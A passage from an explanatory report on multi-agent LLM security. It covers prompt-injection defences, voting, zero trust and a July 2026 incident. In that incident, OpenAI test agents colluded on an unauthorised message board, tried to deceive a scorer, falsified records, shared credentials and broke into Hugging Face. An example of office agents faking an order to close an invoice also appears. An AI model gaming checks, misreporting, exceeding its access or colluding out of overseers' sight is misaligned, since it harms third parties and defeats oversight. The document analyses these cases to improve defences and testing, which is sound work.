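Any reputation score assumes that past behaviour predicts future behaviour. In the group of seven with three dishonest voters, the majority was right 41.0 per cent of the time. That rises to 81.9 per cent if the three have cheated often and the system has cut their weights to a tenth of an honest voter's. But if they have voted correctly on a hundred small invoices and earned double weight, they hold six votes to the honest members' four and can approve one large fraudulent payment whatever the others do.

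The ratings must also be honest and accurate. If members rate each other, colluders can rate each other highly. Even without collusion, four voters that share a model and make the same mistake would give low ratings to the three that were right. The office should therefore base its scores on later evidence, such as a supplier's confirmation that the money arrived, and cap the weight any voter can gain. It would still learn of a dishonest vote only after the payment.

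### Diverse voters, vetoes and fixed membership

Using different models helps if they fail on different invoices, but the web agents that Chen and colleagues tested often failed on the same tasks. Giving the voters different evidence may help more. In the earlier example, one invoice in ten deceived every voter. Suppose the office adds a voter that ignores the invoice and checks with the supplier, using contact details already on record. If this voter catches 80 per cent of the forgeries and can stop a payment, the number that get through falls from ten in a hundred invoices to two. The method fails if an attacker has already changed the contact details.

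Letting voters block payments suits the office because an overpayment is usually harder to undo than a delay. At the extreme, the office could require all seven voters to approve each payment. A fraudulent invoice would then be approved only if every honest voter made a mistake, which happens 0.2^4, or 0.16 per cent, of the time when three voters are dishonest. This rule works against a dishonest majority, provided that at least one honest voter recognises the fraud. But seven honest voters would unanimously approve a genuine invoice only 21 per cent of the time, and a single dishonest voter could block every payment. The rule is practical only with very accurate voters, or for rare payments that a clerk can review.

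Counting rules also depend on who can become a voter. According to Yang and colleagues, a claim that a system tolerates some fraction of malicious agents is incomplete unless the system controls who joins and how new agents inherit trust. If two of the seven voters are dishonest and can create others, adding one breaks the one-third limit, and adding four gives them a majority of six to five. The office can prevent this with a list of voters that only staff can change. An open network of agents from many companies has no such list, and an attacker there may find it easier to register new voters than to corrupt existing ones.

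## Combining the defences and testing the whole system

A fixed list of voters protects the purchasing office's decisions on large invoices, but the fraudster's 3,000-euro invoice never goes to a vote. Every defence has a gap like this, so the office needs several defences and has to find out which gaps remain when they all run together.

### A main defence for each class

Jing and colleagues sort defences by the boundary they protect, which may lie between a user and an agent, an agent and its tools, a decision and the resulting action, two agents, or the whole system and its surroundings. The table below similarly shows where the main defence against each of the nine classes acts.

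| Class | Main defence | Where it acts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | A detector on incoming text, and a model trained to resist attacks | Where users and documents enter the system | Attacks adapted to the detector and the model |
| Unpredictable abilities | Ability tests, and a model no more capable than its job requires | Before the system runs | Abilities that the tests did not reveal |
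| Data leakage | Differential privacy, and keeping secrets out of the context | In training and on the agent's input | Secrets that the task requires |
| Toxic or misaligned output | Preference training, and comparison with the source documents | In training and on the agent's output | Polite falsehoods that no document contradicts |
| Expanded attack surface | Fewer links and separate memories | Between agents | A single lie sent over a link the work needs |
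| Over-permissive integration | Permission scopes that ordinary software enforces | Between a decision and the action | Harm that stays within the scope |
| Insecure communication | Signatures and encryption | Between agents | False statements from a genuine agent |
| Consensus manipulation | Voters with separate evidence, and a fixed list of members | Where the system counts votes | Collusion, and errors that all the voters share |
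| Cross-context leakage | A monitor that remembers earlier answers | Between the agents and the person asking | Questions spread over time or among several people |

A false account number in an ordinary-looking summary gets past several of these defences at once. The reader's signature on the summary is valid, the summary needs only one link, and a toxicity filter doesn't flag it. An office with all three defences could still lose the 3,000 euros.

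Jing and colleagues classify each attack by the boundary that fails first. In the theft, that is the boundary between the system and its surroundings, where the system starts to treat a supplier's text as an instruction. But the most reliable place to stop the theft is at the end of the attack, where a permission scope can block the transfer. Classifying an attack by where it begins therefore helps to explain it, but a defender may do better to start with a different boundary.

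### Perimeter security and zero trust

Perimeter security checks whatever enters a system and then trusts it. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards institute, compares the trusted area to the part of an airport beyond the security checkpoint, where everyone can move about after a single check. Zero trust, the alternative, makes that area as small as possible by putting a check next to each resource.

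Their design has three parts. A policy engine decides whether to grant access, a policy administrator opens or closes the connection, and an enforcement point carries the traffic or blocks it. In the purchasing office, an enforcement point would stand in front of the bank connection. When the payments agent requested a transfer, the engine would check the requester's identity, the state of its software, and whether the request was unusual. Approval would give access to the bank but not to the supplier records, which would need a separate decision.

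Liu and colleagues follow this standard and compare the two approaches for multi-LLM systems.

| | Perimeter security | Zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it trusts | Every component inside the boundary | No component unconditionally |
| Typical mechanisms | Adversarial training, differential privacy, secure hardware, firewalls | Short-lived credentials, permissions that depend on context, isolation, constant monitoring |
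| Adoption | One mechanism at a time | Several mechanisms that have to work together |
| Training cost | High | Fairly low |
| Running cost | Medium | High |
| Main weakness | An intruder who gets in can move freely | Great complexity and expense, and possibly a slower system |

The cost ratings are the survey's judgements, and no measurements of two comparable systems support them. The low training cost given for zero trust is also misleading. Checking every request does not stop a model from reproducing its training data, so an office that adopted zero trust might still need differential privacy. Liu and colleagues call such training methods perimeter defences, but Rose and colleagues mainly address trust based on a device's location in a network.

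Zero trust clearly helps when an intruder steals one agent's credentials. Someone who obtained the reader's key could impersonate the reader, but a separate check would keep them out of the supplier records. It helps much less when an attacker deceives an agent. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with valid credentials can still do whatever those credentials allow. Two years before ChatGPT came out, they also warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into acting on the attacker's behalf, which describes the fraudster's method well.

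Liu and colleagues illustrate the full design with a self-driving car but do not build or test it, and some details suggest that it would need changes. The policy engine is a language model in the cloud, although their own survey cites GPT-4.1's poor results on complex permissions. Every message between models passes through a gateway in the cloud, so if a car lost its connection, its own perception and planning models could be unable to communicate. Each sender also encrypts messages with its own public key, so the receiver would be unable to read them.

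The policy engine also becomes the most valuable target. An attacker who controls it can approve anything, and one who makes it unreachable can stop all work. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every change to the engine and running copies of it in several places.

Liu and colleagues warn that applying some zero-trust principles without the others may create serious weaknesses, for example if a system verifies identities but does not monitor what agents do afterwards. Rose and colleagues, however, expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter security, and advise them to adopt zero trust one use at a time. The office can follow both pieces of advice if it keeps its existing protections while it adds new ones. It could put strict checks on payments first and leave its firewall in place for everything else.

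### Fourteen attacks and four defences

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tests four defences, separately and together, on a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator assigns work to the other agents, which fetch company filings, run calculations, analyse the results, check them against regulations and write the output. The attacker controls text that at least one agent reads, but not the agents themselves.

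The researchers defined 14 ways to inject instructions, wrote 50 attack texts for each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. They ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three rates for each method. The 14 methods fall into four categories:

- Three use direct input from the user, for example text that imitates a system message.
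- Four use the results or descriptions of tools, such as a document with hidden instructions.
- Four use messages between agents, including responses so long that they push the receiver's own instructions out of its context.
- Three disrupt the orchestrator's coordination, for example by keeping it from ending a compromised job.

In the baseline, the agents were protected only by written instructions to reject unauthorised requests. The first defence added a signature to each message and a record of who had contributed to it. The second was a filter at every agent's boundary that checked each message's format and length and looked for instructions in it. The third limited each agent to the tools for its role and enforced the limits outside the model. The fourth was a monitoring agent that looked for unusual patterns of communication.

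The table below shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last column shows what the combination would let through if each defence missed attacks independently of the others, and is not a result from the study.

| Category | Baseline | Signatures | Filter | Tool limits | Monitor | All four | All four, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19 | 19 | 8.4 | 19 | 14 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
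| Tool results | 43 | 43 | 9.5 | 34 | 38 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Messages between agents | 31 | 2.8 | 31 | 31 | 24 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Orchestrator | 28 | 18 | 22 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

No single defence worked well in every category, which is the best argument in the study for combining them. The exact figures are less convincing. Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. The baseline is correct if each category counts in proportion to its number of methods, but the same calculation for the combined defences gives

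(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2 per cent.

The reported 4.2 happens to be the average of the first two categories alone, which may be how the mistake arose.

A more serious problem is that the combined rates do not match the number of attempts. Three methods with 50 attempts each make 150 attempts on user input. Five successes would be 3.3 per cent and six would be 4.0 per cent, so 3.8 per cent is impossible. The other three combined rates are also impossible with 50 attempts per method. The researchers may have repeated the attempts or averaged several runs, but they do not mention doing either.

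In three of the four categories, the combined defences did better than they would have if their failures were independent. Combined defences usually do worse than that, because an attack that is hard for one defence to catch tends to be hard for the next. These defences may have complemented each other unusually well, but the paper contains no evidence of this.

### Why signatures seemed to work so well

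Signatures apparently cut the success rate of message-based attacks from 31 to 2.8 per cent. This is surprising, because the attacker in this study deceives genuine agents, and a deceived agent signs its harmful message with its own valid key.

One possible explanation is that the researchers inserted the harmful messages directly into the channel without signatures. The receiving agents would then have rejected them, but the test would have measured resistance to forgery rather than deception. Another possible explanation is that the record of contributors exposed the text's outside origin. However, the paper describes agents quarantining unsigned messages and gives no rule for signed messages that draw on outside text.

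The result also conflicts with the paper's explanation that signatures stopped three of the four methods that use messages. The fourth, the overlong response, succeeded 28 per cent of the time at the baseline. If that rate held and the other three methods never worked, the average would be 28 / 4, or 7 per cent. The filter limits the length of every message, so it should have stopped the overlong responses, yet the rate with the filter alone stayed at 31 per cent.

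The result for tool limits is easier to believe. Paul and Nandy report that the limits blocked every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool, but attacks through messages still succeeded 31 per cent of the time. An agent can do harm with the tools it is allowed to use, for example by approving a document it should have rejected. In the purchasing office, the payments agent can pay a fraudster with the tools it already has.

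The paper also reports that four of the six agents (67 per cent) were vulnerable. Its list of attacks names only four agents as targets, apart from two methods that could target any agent. The figure may therefore reflect which agents the researchers chose to target, and is weak evidence that the other two were safe.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist more of the attacks at the baseline, so the defences would add less. But the results probably understate how often attacks would get past the defences, because the researchers revised the attack texts to get past the agents' written instructions but did not adapt them to the four defences. They acknowledge this limit and cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time against leading defences. The study supports using defences at several boundaries, but an office should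 not expect a rate as low as 4.2 per cent against a determined attacker.

### What the rates mean in daily use

Even if 4.2 per cent were right, it would apply to a single attempt. If attempts succeed independently, the probability that at least one of 50 works is

1 − (1 − 0.042)^50 ≈ 0.88.

With the corrected rate of 3.2 per cent, it is still about 80 per cent.

The defences mainly delay a successful attack. At the baseline rate of 31.2 per cent, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within two attempts. At 4.2 per cent, it takes 17. If the office notices the attack and blocks the sender after five attempts, the attacker's chance of success at the lower rate is 19 per cent. A low success rate therefore helps much more when somebody responds to the failed attempts.

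The 88 per cent figure shows the rough size of the problem but is not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent. If the filter always catches a particular text, fifty copies of it will all fail, so repetition may help an attacker less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than predicted.

False alarms also add up. Paul and Nandy give their filter a false-positive rate of 2.3 per cent but do not state whether this applies to messages or to whole jobs. If it applies to each message and the errors are independent, the share of harmless jobs with at least one false alarm, at 15 messages per job, is

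1 − (1 − 0.023)^15 ≈ 0.29.

Out of a hundred harmless jobs, 29 would stop for review. At three minutes each, a clerk would spend about an hour and a half reviewing them. If the 2.3 per cent applies to whole jobs, the reviews would take about seven minutes in total.

The computing delay is trivial by comparison. Signatures add 3 milliseconds per message and the filter adds 12, so 15 messages take 225 milliseconds longer, which is 4.7 per cent of the job's original 4.8 seconds. The monitor adds no delay because it works alongside the other agents, but for the same reason its alarms may come too late to stop a payment.

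### Five questions to ask of a defence

Yang and colleagues compare defences by asking which path to harm each one interrupts, what it can observe, how and when it can intervene, what it has to trust, and what recovery is still possible if it fails. The table applies these questions to two defences for the office. One is a rule that allows payments only to accounts staff confirmed at least a week ago, and the other is a detector that screens incoming documents for hidden instructions.

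| Question | Payment rule | Document detector |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Every route that ends in a transfer to a new account | Routes that begin with instructions hidden in a document |
| Observation | The account number and the date staff confirmed it | The text of the document, but not what agents later do with it |
| Intervention | Refuses the transfer before the bank receives it | Holds the document before the reader opens it |
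| Trust | The supplier records, and the staff who confirm them | The detector itself, and the software that sends it every document |
| Recovery | The office may never get the money back | The office can still correct its records and stop the payment |

The office would want both the detector and the payment rule. The detector can keep false information out of the records, which the payment rule cannot do. The payment rule still works when a false account number arrives without a hidden instruction, for example in an invoice that prints the wrong account.

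The question about trust has to be asked again whenever the system changes. Suppose the office later lets suppliers confirm their own account numbers through a web form. The payment rule's software would be the same, but a fraudster with a supplier's password could now satisfy the rule. Yang and colleagues write that changes in, for example, membership, routing, delegation or shared state can undermine a defence in this way.

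### Other routes and lasting damage

A defence that blocks one route may leave others open. In the office, a false account number could reach the payments agent through the orchestrator's message, the shared case file or an altered supplier record. If each route works 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who tries all three with one invoice succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Making the orchestrator's messages perfectly safe lowers this only to 51 per cent. An attacker who uses one route at a time can switch to another and still succeed 30 per cent of the time.

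The payment rule covers all three routes because they all end in the same transfer, but it does not cover harm done in other ways. For example, a clerk might find the false number in the case file and pay the supplier by hand through the bank's website. The office has to trace the routes to each kind of harm, including those where a person takes the last step.

Defences can open new routes for attack. A monitoring agent that reads every message also reads every injected instruction, so an attacker could write one meant for the monitor. Logs and access rules are also useful to an intruder because they show which accounts can reach the money. Rose and colleagues recommend the strictest access controls for both.

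Blocking every route would contain an attack but not undo it, because copies of the false account number would remain. If there are twelve copies and a search finds each one independently with probability 0.9, it will find all of them only 28 per cent of the time (0.9^12). Jing and colleagues note that shared memory makes this kind of rollback much harder than in a single-agent system.

Liu and colleagues describe SagaLLM, which prepares for recovery in advance by pairing each working agent with another that can reverse its actions, while separate agents check the results. This works well for a changed supplier record, provided the reversing agent knows the earlier value, but it cannot reverse a bank transfer.

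### A protocol for testing the combination

A test of the whole system should begin by defining what counts as a successful attack. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations, 13 of which calculated their own attack success rates. These rates counted different events, so 60 per cent in one evaluation may not mean the same as 60 per cent in another. They recommend stating whether a rate is per agent, per message or per run. The office could count a run as a successful attack if a simulated bank receives a transfer to an account that the supplier does not own.

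It should also record how far each attack got. Suppose two versions of the office each process 200 poisoned invoices.

| Stage reached | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| The reader repeats the false account number | 8 | 150 |
| The orchestrator requests a payment to it | 7 | 140 |
| The bank receives the transfer | 6 | 6 |

Both versions have a success rate of 3 per cent per run, but the second relies almost entirely on the last check. If a software update disabled that check, the number of thefts could rise from 6 to 140 in the second version, compared with 6 to 7 in the first.

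The baseline has to use the same models, tasks, attacker and number of attempts as the defended system, so that the two differ only in the defences. After testing all the defences together, the office should remove them one at a time. Paul and Nandy tested each of their four defences alone and then all four together, which does not show whether three would have been enough. To find out whether an attack depends on a link between agents, the office also has to repeat the attack with that link cut, which few evaluations do.

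The attacker should know about all the defences and adapt to them. The office has to limit the number of attempts, for example to 64 per task, and report success after both the first attempt and the last. For comparison, it should repeat the original attack the same number of times. The attacker should also be free to target the monitor or switch to another route, as a real attacker would.

Both the baseline and the defended system should also process a batch of ordinary invoices, since a system that rejected every message would have an attack success rate of zero. Paul and Nandy measured delay and false positives but did not report whether their agents still analysed the financial documents correctly.

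To check recovery, the office could plant a false account number for a supplier in a test copy of its system, let the agents work normally for a simulated week, and then carry out its recovery plan. It should then process new invoices from that supplier, even if a search finds no copies of the number, because the search may have missed a reworded copy that an agent can still use.

The number of runs the office needs depends on the rate of successful attacks it wants to rule out. By the same calculation as for ability tests, it needs about 300 independent runs without a successful attack to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 for 0.1 per cent.

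When an attack succeeds, a log of events may not be enough to identify the cause. Twenty of the 44 evaluations recorded full logs, but Yang and colleagues found only one of those 20 that also reported which events depended on which. A log might show that the reader opened a poisoned invoice, the database agent changed a record and the payments agent then made a transfer, but the transfer might have happened anyway. To find out, the office can replay the run with the correct account number in place of the false one and see whether the transfer changes.

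Others can repeat a test only if they know how it was set up. Of the 44 evaluations, 32 gave information about the models and only 18 gave the exact number of agents. The office should record the model versions, the settings, the starting contents of memory, and the version of the program or model that scored the results. It should repeat the test after any major change.

### Agents that join and leave

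In 42 of the 44 evaluations, the same agents took part throughout. The other two allowed agents to create new ones, but only to a limited extent and under a single administrator. Many of the evaluations also used synthetic tasks with roles set in advance. These evaluations show little about how a system admits an unknown agent, changes its trust in that agent over time, or withdraws its access.

Even an office with five agents eventually has to replace one. Suppose it ends its contract with the company that supplies the checker and installs a new one. A test should confirm that the system rejects messages signed with the old checker's key, cancels any authority the old checker passed on, and no longer counts its votes on unpaid invoices. The test should also confirm that the new checker doesn't inherit the old one's reputation, even if both have the same name.

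For systems whose agents come from many companies, Yang and colleagues recommend tests that use independently managed agents and cover every stage from discovery and admission to removal. Without such tests, a low attack success rate applies only to the agents the researchers chose at the start.

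## Classifying a real incident and comparing other schemes

A test of a multi-LLM system normally starts from a list of its agents and the links between them. In July 2026, however, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had deceived the agents or told them to do it, so the incident is hard to place in a classification that mostly assumes an attacker.

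### What happened in July 2026

Most of the public evidence comes from two reports. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The other report is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

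OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a hidden string from a program. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

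On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message on a shared internal service, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted there. By 13 July, agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without exploiting anything. But they expected the scorer to read the record of each run and reject a string obtained this way, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. METR understands that OpenAI used no such check, and that the agents could have received full marks by submitting the strings.

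The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Agents looked for records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked, and they eventually reached production systems and private data. METR used a model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The labels included interest in the scorer for 97 agents, interest in task solutions or other agents' records for 89, and helping other agents for 21.

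The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the reported motives. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long for a person to read, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. METR caught the model making errors and could not rule out deliberate distortion, since agents running on the same model had joined the attack.

### What the model brought and what the exchange added

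The procedure for classifying a threat starts by identifying the harm, the attacker's position and what counts as success. The main harm in this incident is unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems, and success is easy to define. The attacker's position must be left blank unless the agents themselves count as attackers.

A single agent could in principle break into a company, so the next step is to cut every route between the agents and rerun the same tasks. METR could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

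Earlier events give some idea of what lone agents would do. On 8 May, before OpenAI's first recorded case of agents leaving each other messages, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that required files it could not open. According to OpenAI, it tried to break into an internal service to get internet access, and failed. On 13 May, another agent used a stranger's Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file, apparently on its own initiative. These agents may have run on earlier versions of the model, so they are only loosely comparable to the agents in July. But the events suggest that single agents were already ready to go beyond their tasks, which makes that part of the threat intra-LLM.

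Exchanging messages probably had its largest effect on the number of attackers. After one agent showed that an attack on Hugging Face could work, the share of agents on the message board that took part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90, which looks like an interaction-amplified effect. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

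Sharing also made it easier to combine discoveries. Suppose a break-in requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of making each one. An isolated agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents succeeds is about 0.12 per cent. If the agents share what they find, only one agent has to make each discovery. The chance that all 1,200 miss a particular one is 0.99^1200, or about six in a million, so the group is almost certain to succeed.

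This calculation exaggerates the group's advantage, because an agent that makes one discovery is probably better than average at making the next. In the real attack, one agent found the first way into existing accounts and then the first way to extract data from a server. It might have made a lot of progress alone, but it seems to have started looking only because another agent had asked on the board.

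Some of what the agents did was impossible without a group, which makes it a composition-induced effect. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot observe how the scorer handles that answer. On the board, agents near the end of their runs arranged for information about the scoring to reach those still working. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, sometimes under pressure from agents whose job was to recruit volunteers.

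METR thinks that even long-running agents of similar ability could probably not have reached several of the group's technical milestones alone. It adds that more experiments would be needed to know how difficult these were, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents instead of helping them. A useful experiment would give the same model the same tasks in a closed copy of the environment, with simulated outside companies as possible targets. It would need at least four conditions:

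- agents that cannot communicate at all
- agents with a shared message board
- agents with a board that passes on facts but blocks requests and assignments
- one agent with as much computing time as a whole group

The first two would show whether the link matters. The third would separate the effect of information from that of social pressure, and the fourth would test METR's claim about long-running agents. Each condition should include solvable and impossible tasks. The researchers would also have to count each group as one observation, because agents on the same board influence one another. A result of 700 attackers out of 1,200 on one board is therefore a single observation. Twenty boards of fifty agents would be much more informative than one board of a thousand.

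Even with this experiment, we might assign part of the cause to the wrong level. OpenAI reports that agents were already using an unintended message board while the main model was in training. If training rewarded agents for answers they got through the board, the model may have learned to look for other agents. Cutting the links during the test would then make this tendency look inherited, even though links during training had produced it. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could also explain the tendency. METR's investigation did not cover the causes in training.

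### Coordination without an attacker

The incident fits the definition of an inter-LLM threat, because the relations between agents very probably made the harm worse. But none of Liu and colleagues' five inter-LLM classes describes it well.

An expanded attack surface starts with a compromised agent, but nobody had compromised these agents. Over-permissive integration fits the first messages, which the agents sent using access that OpenAI had given them, but they later took access that nobody had given them. Insecure communication involves outsiders tampering with a legitimate channel, whereas here the messages were mostly genuine and the channel itself was unauthorised. The incident also lacked the liar in an honest group that consensus manipulation requires, and the questioner that cross-context leakage requires. Among the intra-LLM classes, misaligned output does not require an attacker,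 but it covers bad answers, not a joint operation over several days.

The incident did involve defects, since the tasks were impossible, the isolation failed, and the monitoring missed a great deal. The two-level division can classify each of these as a fault in a model or a connection, but it has no obvious category for what the agents then did together.

This matters for the choice of defence because several protections against a dishonest member also help a group united in doing harm. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign their messages. At least 19 published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures authenticated the senders, which also made the unauthorised group better organised.

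The agents were also poor monitors of one another. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. METR's search of the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

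OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the problem. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using an internal service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the known vulnerability and replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not know at the time how significant the communication was. A checklist with an entry for unauthorised coordination might have helped them recognise it as a separate threat, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

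A milder version could happen in the purchasing office. Suppose the manager tells the agents to leave no invoice open at the end of the month, and one invoice has no matching order. The checker notes in the case file that it cannot approve the invoice without an order. The database agent creates one with a suitable date, the checker approves the invoice, and the payments agent pays it. The office has a false record and an unauthorised purchase, although no fraudster or hidden instruction was involved. A tester who only sent in poisoned invoices would miss this, so the office should also give its agents some tasks that they cannot complete honestly, and check whether they report the problem or work around it together.

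### Sorting by source, partner or owner

Gan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Risks*, sort threats by source (the input, the model, or both) and by type (security and safety, privacy, or ethics). They designed this scheme because threats often involve several parts of an agent. For example, an instruction that hijacks an agent's goal may come from a user or a database, but in both cases it reaches the model as input.

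Their scheme handles the start of the incident better than the two-level division does. They define a model flaw as a defect that causes harm even when the input is benign. An agent that tries to cheat on an ordinary test task fits this category, under security and safety, and the theft of private data adds a privacy entry. This classification points to the model's training, where at least part of the problem probably lies.

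Gan and colleagues' scheme fits the agents that joined later less well. Their input was no longer benign, because it included requests from other agents to help with the attack. But the scheme attributes problematic inputs to attackers, and these requests came from agents pursuing the same goal as the recipients. The scheme also treats other agents as one external source among several, so a table of sources and types would look the same for one attacker as for 700. The model flaws it lists are hallucination, memorisation and bias, none of which describes an agent that knowingly exceeds its task.

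Another scheme sorts threats by whether the agent is communicating with a user, another agent, or the tools and services in its environment. The message board then falls under communication between agents, and the intrusion under communication with the environment. The false records that some agents created to deceive the scorer would fall under communication with whoever assigns and assesses the work. At least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such falsified steps, all of which were apparently small tests.

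The scheme's main advantage is that a designer can use it before anything goes wrong, by checking a diagram of the system one connection at a time. Applied to the incident, it separates three problems that need different fixes, but it doesn't show that the first led to the other two. A diagram of OpenAI's test would also have had no connections between agents to check.

Ko and colleagues organise threats around agents with different owners. Their seven challenges fit the incident to very different degrees.

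| Challenge | What it concerns | Fit with the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Unvetted dynamic grouping | Agents form temporary teams that nobody has checked | Very good |
| Collusion control | Useful cooperation turns into harmful coordination | Very good |
| Conflicting incentives and goals | Agents favour their owners over the common task | Poor, since the agents had one owner |
| Distributed self-tuning | Agents learn from one another and drift from their purpose | Possible, if the early message boards affected training |
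| Obscure provenance | Nobody can trace which agent's data led to an action | Good |
| Context bypass | Harmless-looking answers combine into a leak | Poor |
| Confidentiality and integrity between owners | Private processing makes results hard to verify | Poor |

The first two rows describe the incident better than any of Liu and colleagues' nine classes. Ko and colleagues also point out that banning all collusion would ban cooperation too, and that the side effects of cooperation are hard to predict.

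They also propose measurements, such as the share of decisions that agents make without involving their peers. For agents that are supposed to be isolated, that share should be exactly 1, so any lower figure would be a warning. Their example threshold for halting a system, 0.9, would be much too lenient here. Calculating the share would also require knowing where to look for contact between agents.

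The scheme's weakness in this case is its explanation of why such threats go unnoticed. Ko and colleagues emphasise the lack of a shared authority that can see all the messages. But every agent in the attack belonged to OpenAI, which could in principle have inspected everything. Hugging Face, the victim, was a separate organisation but had no agent in the group. Having a single owner evidently does not ensure that such threats are noticed if nobody is looking for coordination.

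### Following the path to the harm

Yang and colleagues describe an attack as a path from an adversary, through one or more interfaces, to a risk. The interfaces are the points where something passes into or through the system:

- the admission of users, agents and data
- the transfer of messages
- the storage and reuse of information
- the transfer and use of authority
- joint decisions
- detection and intervention

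The path may end in one or more of seven risks, and six of them fit the incident reasonably well.

| Risk | What fails | In the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Harmful influence spreads beyond the agent where it began | Methods of cheating spread through the board |
| Independence | Agents that should give separate evidence depend on one another | Separate test runs shared their results |
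| Collective decisions | An attacker changes a protected vote or agreement | No clear match, since there was no official vote |
| Goals and conduct | Interaction redirects agents beyond an authorised limit | Agents left their tasks to attack Hugging Face |
| Confidentiality | Protected information reaches an agent with no right to it | Agents posted credentials and private data |
| Authorisation | Instructions or authority have effects outside their purpose | Agents acted on assignments that nobody had the right to give |
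| Availability | One group's activity deprives others of a shared service | Agents' traffic caused the outage in early July |

The loss of independence is easy to overlook, and none of the other schemes highlights it. It matters because OpenAI was running these tests to measure what a model can do, and a score achieved with help from hundreds of other agents doesn't measure what one agent can do alone.

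Because six of the seven labels match, the labels alone are little help in identifying what mattered most. The order of events is more informative, and Yang and colleagues identify eight recurring paths that can be used to describe it.

| Path | How the harm travels | Usual attacker | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and composition | Acceptable inputs become harmful in combination | Outsider or user | Collective decisions, authorisation |
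| Propagation and persistence | Influence spreads or remains in memory | Outsider or member | Containment |
| Routing and roles | Someone changes who receives messages or does which job | Member or infrastructure | Containment, collective decisions, authorisation |
| Coordination and manipulation | Members collude or sway the group | Member | Independence, collective decisions |
| Steering by peers or stored state | Other agents' messages change later behaviour | Member | Goals and conduct |
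| Leakage between agents | Information passes to agents that should not have it | User, member or infrastructure | Confidentiality |
| Delegation | A request gains authority as agents pass it on | Outsider or member | Authorisation |
| Shared resources and controls | One party overloads or disrupts what others need | Member or infrastructure | Availability |

The incident combines propagation, steering, leakage and delegation. Agents found one another through a shared service, and their methods stayed on the board after the runs that produced them had ended. Other agents' messages then drew hundreds of agents away from their own tasks, and the credentials they shared gave them access to Hugging Face. Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence for steering, which makes the incident a valuable case, but only a comparison with isolated agents could show that the messages caused the change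 in behaviour.

Every path in the table starts with an attacker. The member attacker is the closest match to this incident, but nobody controlled these agents. However, Yang and colleagues recommend elsewhere that the record of an attack begin with the first event under an adversary's influence "or violated trust boundary". The path can therefore start on 8 July, when one supposedly isolated agent left a message for others. This describes how the harm developed, but not what led the model to cause it. Gan and colleagues' category of model flaws is more useful for explaining that.

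### Choosing a scheme

Sorting by communication partner is the most practical starting point for a design review, because the reviewers already have a diagram and can ask what could go wrong at each connection. They should add the connections that agents could create through a shared service, even if nobody intends them to communicate. If the agents have different owners, the reviewers should also go through Ko and colleagues' seven challenges. The purchasing office has only one owner, but it would still benefit from the first two.

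An incident report should follow Yang and colleagues' path, because readers need to know what happened, in what order, and where someone could have intervened. The path should begin with the first boundary that failed, whether or not there was an attacker. The report should also state separately whether the first harmful step came from an input, the model or both, as Gan and colleagues do. Otherwise, the developer might repair a connection without examining the model's behaviour.

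For comparing research, the most useful labels are those for the role of interaction, from inherited to structurally multi-agent. To apply them, researchers must say what they removed or varied, so readers can compare two studies with the same label on that point. The seven risks can then specify the outcome. Readers can compare two studies that both measure how often agents exceed an authorised limit, with and without a message board, whereas two studies described only as being about "rogue agents" may have little in common.
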